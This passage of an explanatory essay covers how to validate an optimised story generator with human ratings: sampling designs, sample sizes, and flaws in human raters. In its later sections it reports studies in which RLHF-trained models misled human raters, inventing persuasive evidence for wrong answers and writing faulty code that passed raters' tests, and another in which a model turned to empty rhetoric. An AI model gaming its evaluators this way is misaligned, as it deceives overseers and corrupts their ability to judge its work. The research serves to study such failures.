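The simplest plan is to draw stories at random from the output the publisher will use. If the publisher keeps the best of 100 stories per prompt, the sample should come from the stories it keeps. The formulas above fail if an editor chooses interesting stories for the sample, or if readers skip the long ones, because the labelled stories then don't represent the rest.

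Random samples contain few stories from the very top of the scale, where gaming is most likely. Suppose 5% of the stories score above 0.95. A random sample of 200 includes about ten of them, too few to judge that group. The publisher could instead draw 100 from the top group and 100 from the others, then weight each group by its share of the whole collection. If readers find 40% of the top group and 25% of the others hopeful, the share overall is

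0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.25 = 25.8%

Without the weights, the publisher would report 32.5%. Oversampling reduces the margin of error for the top group from about 30 points to under 10, but increases the margin for the whole collection from 6 points to 8. It is therefore best for questions about high scorers. It can also make the overall estimate more precise when the property is rare and the classifier flags most cases of it, as with the bleak stories that made up 0.5% of a collection.

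*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) presents another way to choose texts for estimating how well a judge's scores correlate with people's. The method draws 20 random subsets and keeps the one in which the judge's correlation with other language models is closest to its value across the whole collection. People label only that subset. Over 15 datasets, this needed 32.5% fewer human labels than random selection for the same accuracy. But the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be right on average, and the method relies on other models' scores to identify typical subsets. After optimisation, those models may share the judge's errors, so random selection is safer in that case.

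Whichever plan it chooses, the publisher should have the same readers label old and new stories together, in random order and without knowing which generator wrote them. If the publisher compared new labels with last year's, any difference could come from a change in the readers as well as in the stories. Using the same prompts for both generators also helps, because a story about a funeral and one about a reunion differ in hopefulness whichever generator writes them.

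### How many labels it takes

These sample sizes give an 80% chance of detecting a change at the usual 5% significance level, assuming readers make no errors. In the first two rows, the share of hopeful stories rises by 5 or 15 percentage points from 30% before optimisation.

| Design | 5-point change | 15-point change |
|---|---|---|
| Separate random samples, each story labelled hopeful or not | 1,380 stories per generator | 160 stories per generator |
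| Both generators on the same prompts, labels differing in 30% of pairs | 940 pairs | 100 pairs |
| Readers pick the more hopeful story, and the new generator wins 55% or 65% of pairs | 780 pairs | 85 pairs |

Detecting a change one third as large takes about nine times as many labels. The publisher could therefore start with 100 pairs, which would probably be enough to detect a large improvement, and pay for hundreds more only if a small improvement would matter.

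The points in the last row measure win rate, not the share of hopeful stories, so its smaller sample size isn't directly comparable with the others. Suppose readers always prefer a hopeful story to one that isn't, and choose at random when both are alike. A rise of 5 points in the share of hopeful stories then raises the win rate by only 2.5 points, to 52.5%, and detecting that takes about 3,100 pairs. Direct comparison is more efficient when readers can see small differences between two hopeful stories. It can't show what share of stories is hopeful, because the new generator could win most comparisons even if both generators write bleak stories.

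Automatic scores reduce the number of human labels needed only to the extent that the classifier predicts human ratings. With separate samples and a 5-point change, the publisher's classifier would cut the labels needed for the old generator from 1,380 to about 550. For the optimised generator, the publisher would still need nearly 1,200.

### What sixty pairs can support

Many researchers can run only a very small check. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, altered the internal activity of chat models to make their writing less recognisable as AI-generated. They used an AI-text detector's score to choose where in each model to intervene. A lower score could mean that the text had got worse, so they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare the altered models' writing with that of the ordinary chat models and the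 base models, which had no chat training.

One of the researchers then rated 60 pairs of texts, 20 for each comparison, for fluency and relevance on a five-point scale. The interface hid which model had written each text and balanced the order of the two. In all three comparisons, on both measures, the rater's preference pointed in the same direction as Claude's. On average, the ordinary models scored 0.50 points above the altered ones for fluency and 0.86 above the base models. For relevance, the gaps were 0.00 and 1.00.

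With 20 pairs and no ties, one side has to win at least 15 for a statistically significant result, so a check of this size reliably detects only win rates of about 80% or more. Claude preferred the ordinary models to the base models in 94% of fluency comparisons and 97% of relevance comparisons. The human check could easily have exposed an error of that size, and it found none. But Claude preferred the altered models to the base models in only 66% of fluency comparisons, and 20 pairs would detect a preference of that strength less than a third of the time.

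The average gaps are uncertain too. If the differences between paired ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2, plausible on a five-point scale, the 95% interval for the 0.50-point gap in fluency would run from about −0.1 to 1.1. The check therefore supports the claim that the alteration did not ruin the writing, but it doesn't establish that the altered models' loss of fluency was smaller than the base models' shortfall, which is the comparison Anand and colleagues emphasise.

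The same check works better as a way to find unexpected faults. The rater read 40 altered texts. If these were all different, there was a 99% chance that at least one would show a fault that affects 10% of such texts, and a 55% chance for a fault that affects 2%. The altered texts tended to be plainer and to have fewer headings, so a rater who had worked on the project might have recognised them even with the labels hidden.

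## Whether human ratings are themselves a sound standard

Chaganty and colleagues define a text's quality as the average human judgement of it. Under that definition, a large enough random sample of ratings can't be wrong. Many evaluations rely on the same definition without stating it. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, an LLM judge strongly favoured LLM-written stories where people saw little difference. It gave every LLM-written story a perfect score for originality and several other qualities, so those scores can't be used to compare the stories with each other. But the judge's preference for LLM-written stories is a bias only if the people were right.

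Critics of the assumption that human ratings are a sound standard treat them as another proxy, with errors that depend on who the raters are, how carefully they read, and what question they are asked.

### What crowd workers missed

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked 780 crowd workers to judge whether stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or a machine. Each worker read five texts. Workers who saw text from GPT-2 were right 57.9% of the time. Accuracy fell to 49.9%, no better than guessing, among those who saw text from the newer GPT-3. Three kinds of brief training raised accuracy on GPT-3 text only to between 52% and 55%.

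GPT-3's stories may have been as good as the Reddit stories mixed in with them, so failing to spot the machine doesn't prove that the workers misjudged quality. The reasons they gave are more worrying, because almost half of their comments concerned form, such as spelling and style, and only a quarter concerned content, where GPT-3 made most of its mistakes. Some workers took spelling errors as a sign of a human author, and others as a sign of a machine.

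People who often write with language models are now far better at recognizing machine-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), five such people judged whether 300 non-fiction articles were written by humans or machines. Their majority vote was wrong on only one article, although the machine-written ones came from much stronger models than GPT-3.

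*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (2021) tested ratings of quality directly. Crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk rated 200 story excerpts written by humans and 200 by GPT-2 on a five-point scale, with three workers rating each excerpt. The researchers had the human-written set rated on three different days with identical settings. Three English teachers also rated both sets. The table shows the average ratings for relevance to the prompt.

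| Raters and set-up | Human-written | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, separate tasks | 3.71, 3.71 and 3.46 on the three days | 3.44 |
| Crowd workers, both stories side by side | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| English teachers, separate tasks | 3.82 | 2.54 |

A researcher using only the third day's ratings would have concluded that GPT-2 stayed on topic as well as people did. Each run used entirely new workers, and a handful of very productive ones usually supplied a large share of the ratings, so the average depended on who took part, and the day itself probably wasn't the cause. Many workers also read too fast. On average, 42% of the ratings came from workers whose median time per story was under 40 seconds, while the teachers averaged 70 seconds on human-written stories and 87 on GPT-2's.

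Expertise may explain only part of the teachers' advantage. The same three teachers rated both sets of stories, so a strict teacher was strict with both. The crowd workers' ratings clearly separated the two kinds of story only when each worker saw both.

Raters who see texts one at a time can't notice repetition across them. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) measured how much they miss as a result in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*. They had 20 crowd workers rate how typical each sentence was, then trained a simple classifier to tell a model's sentences from human ones. Their score is twice the classifier's error rate, so a score of 1 means the classifier did no better than chance. For news headlines, making the generator favour its most probable words raised the score from 0.58 to 0.92 when the classifier used only the human ratings. When it also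 used each sentence's probability under the generator, the score fell from 0.53 to 0.26. Judged by the ratings alone, the generator seemed much better, but it had lost most of its variety.

### When trained and general readers disagree

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers which of two excerpts was better written. A trained writer had written one excerpt and an AI model the other, both imitating the same famous author, and participants did not know which was which. The AI excerpts came either from models prompted with examples or from GPT-4o fine-tuned on the author's complete works.

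| Readers | Chose the prompted AI | Chose the fine-tuned AI | Agreement within the group (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | about 27% | 58% | 0.41 prompted, 0.67 fine-tuned |
| General readers | about 57% | 70% | 0.08 prompted, 0.12 fine-tuned |

A developer testing the prompted models would have reached opposite conclusions depending on whom it hired.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, analysed the reasons readers gave in the same experiment, which included 131 general readers. The general readers tended to praise writing that flowed well or was easy to follow. The trained writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives and particular images, and quoted the text more often. One general reader complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were unbearably long, although Wallace was known for long sentences.

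The trained readers may not be correct, even though they agreed with each other more than general readers did and gave better reasons. They had written the human excerpts, although nobody judged their own, and they may have recognised the style of AI text. Among the prompted excerpts, trained readers chose a text less often the more confidently an AI detector identified it as machine-written. General readers were much less sensitive to this. The detector caught 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, which the trained readers slightly preferred to human writing. The trained readers may have been marking down clichés, which are a real fault, or anything that sounded like a chatbot. According to Chakrabarty and colleagues, stylistic features, chiefly clichés, accounted for about 16% of the relationship between AI detection and trained readers' preferences.

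Earlier studies also conflict, and their results partly match the kind of reader they used. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists two in which average readers preferred AI writing and two in which literary experts preferred the work of professional authors. The human writers differed too, since one of the studies with average readers compared AI with average writers.

A publisher testing a classifier against human ratings could also accept or reject it depending on whose ratings it used. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), an LLM judge's scores for whether expressions suited their context predicted crowd workers' preferences but not experts'. The judge was weak at this task and the two groups read different texts, so the contrast is only suggestive.

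### Noise, shared bias and real disagreement

Human ratings can misrepresent the concept they are meant to measure for three reasons. The first is noise, the part of a rating that would change if the same person rated the story again. Using more raters averages out noise but not the other two. The second is shared bias, which pushes most raters in the same direction. The third is real disagreement, which arises when people understand the concept differently or respond differently to the text.

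Suppose readers add 8 points on average to the hopefulness of any story that ends at sunrise, and that individual ratings also vary randomly with a standard deviation of 20 points. For k readers, the typical error of the average is

√(8² + 20²/k)

That gives an error of 21.5 points with one reader, 12.0 with five, 8.9 with 25 and 8.2 with 100. After about 25 readers, nearly all the remaining error is the shared bias, which adding similar readers does not remove. All figures about the publisher are illustrative.

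Averaging ratings works very well when noise is the main problem. In Hashimoto and colleagues' study, 20 workers rated how typical each sentence was, and their average rating had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of how often the sentence appeared on Reddit.

When readers really disagree, their average rating is precise but hard to interpret. Suppose half of the publisher's readers find a story about a dying man who plants an orchard very hopeful and rate it 80, while the other half find it bleak and rate it 20. It averages 50 and loses to a second story that everyone rates 55. If 70% of the readers belonged to the first group, the orchard story would average 62 and win, although nobody had changed their mind. On Borsboom's account of validity, one group is mistaken. If hopefulness instead depends on the reader, neither group is mistaken, and a "true" label can only mean something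 like the share of a specified group of readers who call the story hopeful. The publisher should then report that share, because a majority label of "hopeful" doesn't distinguish 51% agreement from 99%.

To tell noise from disagreement, the publisher can ask the same readers again a few weeks later. Readers who repeat their opposite verdicts really disagree. Discussion can help too. Two of the English teachers met to discuss 60 cases on which their ratings had differed most. In about a fifth of the cases, one of them now disagreed with their own earlier rating, and they reached a consensus on 80%. Much of their disagreement therefore came from lapses, or from knowledge that one of them lacked. But consensus doesn't prove that a rating is right, since one teacher may have given way.

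Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some ratings don't express an opinion. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no view. Others form a view on the spot, so their answer depends on the wording or order of the options. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such answers in two sets of ratings used to study chatbot training. When they removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points out of 100.

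Shrinking any panel would change some close verdicts. But the researchers also found that the inconsistency pushed ratings in a particular direction, so averaging would not cancel it. Their consistency filter doesn't establish that the remaining annotators were right. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" would pass every consistency test without measuring what the researchers intended.

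### Raters as a target of optimisation

Human raters' errors matter more when an optimiser can exploit them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually trains a generator against a reward model. In one task, a generator chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 raters could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests.

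The researchers tried two reward models for the questions, one trained on ratings of similar arguments and one on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded passing two simple tests, which imitated how the students checked code. The last column covers only tasks that the generator got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in raters' approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
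|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Approval rose, but the answers were barely more accurate. The trained generators invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong options. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the trained generator's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so lack of effort doesn't explain their errors.

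None of these raters' judgements had entered the training. This was a held-out human evaluation, and it reported progress that had not happened.

Researchers disagree about how often ordinary training has this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examine the original study's code and attribute much of the result to serious bugs. The reward models never received the passage, so they could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. For nearly nine in ten questions, the extract the generator received was too short to work out the answer. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passage, used a newer generator and improved the prompts, accuracy rose to more than 70% and the gaming disappeared. They reran only the version with Chatbot Arena votes and did not repeat the tests with people.

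The original researchers reply that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward models to imitate supervisors who have no time to check a long text. That may be realistic for some companies, but it makes the study poor evidence about a well-run training process. The objection does not affect the other half of the result, that people accepted more wrong answers from a generator trained on a score that rewarded persuasion. A publisher's classifier could be in a similar position if, for example, it were given only the first page of each story.

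*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, but in a simulated marketplace the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words and unverified claims.

### What better protocols can fix

Defenders of human ratings can reply that most of these studies used hurried strangers, and that better methods are affordable. Rating 200 stories cost $144 with crowd workers and $187.50 with English teachers. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a scale, so a publisher should discard each reader's first ratings or treat them as practice. Showing stories side by side needn't cost more, since the crowd workers earned $0.35 for a pair and $0.20 for a single story.

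More time helps raters when the text contains the evidence they need. The correct answers in the passage task came from people who had read the same passages without a time limit, so the raters who had only three minutes could have avoided their mistakes. When the evidence lies outside the text, raters need tools. The students wrote two or three simple tests for a typical program, while the benchmark used 34 on average. Raters can't test a story's hopefulness as they can test a program by running it, but researchers can at least make them finish the story before showing them the rating form.

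Even a fluent explanation from a rater is weak evidence that the rating reflects a considered view. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two chatbot answers and then justify the choice. On four trials per person, the justification page secretly showed the answer they had rejected. People noticed on only 9% of these trials, and their justifications for the swapped answers were as long as those for answers they had actually chosen. One participant praised the accuracy of a rejected answer that confused Lucifer with a planet. Some people may have noticed and said nothing, since 40% showed some sign of awareness, and failing to spot a swap doesn't prove that the original choice was arbitrary. Wu suggests having raters state their criteria before they choose.

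Clark and colleagues recommend moving from isolated ratings of a text's general quality to evaluations that make people consider its usefulness, for example by rating whether its advice would help. The publisher could go further and record whether readers finish a story, or ask them a week later what they remember about its ending. These outcomes are harder to influence with a fashionable phrase, but they are still proxies, because a cliffhanger keeps people reading whether or not the story offers hope.

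### When the classifier learned from the same kind of ratings

The best argument for a final human test is that the optimiser never uses the results. If readers make different mistakes from the training classifier, they have no particular reason to overrate the stories it selected, so even mediocre readers can expose the classifier's errors. Readers without literary training could recognise the faults in the translations full of ellipses or the one-word summaries in Pang and colleagues' experiments.

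This protection weakens as the two sets of errors become more correlated. In the earlier search through 1,000 stories, the winner was truly 18.7 points more hopeful than average, and the classifier's systematic error added another 18.7 points to its score. Suppose readers also have systematic errors of the same overall size. If their errors are unrelated to the classifier's, they will on average report the true gain of about 19 points. They will report 28 points if the correlation is 0.5, and 37 if it is 1.

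A classifier trained on readers' ratings learns their biases along with their good judgement, and it also makes mistakes of its own. A human test can catch the classifier's own mistakes, but the same readers can't reveal the biases it learned from them. Improving the classifier's agreement with its labels removes mainly its own mistakes, so a growing share of the remaining errors comes from the readers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this point about raters who work under sustained strain and may come to favour validating answers. If the held-out ratings come from the same strained workforce, the reward model will appear to agree well with people.

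Noise in the training ratings can distort a reward model's scores without distorting the judgment of the people who check them. Wu trained reward models on comparisons after randomly swapping some of the labels. When half were swapped, the labels contained no information, and using the resulting model to pick the best of up to 64 answers did no better than picking at random, according to a reward model trained on the original labels. The corrupted model's own scores still rose steadily. It had come to favour longer answers, and readers without that preference would have seen no improvement.

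The publisher should therefore do more than recruit new raters for its final test; it should also change how they rate. If crowd workers spent a minute rating each training story for hopefulness, the test could give regular buyers of the publisher's books an evening to read and ask what they expect to happen to the main character. The publisher can also test these readers for a suspected bias with paired edits, such as adding a sunrise to the endings of some stories and having different readers rate each version. If the sunrise raises the classifier's score but not the readers' ratings, the readers can serve as a check on that feature. If it raises both, the publisher has to decide whether a sunrise makes a story more hopeful or only makes it seem so, and more ratings of the same kind can't settle that.
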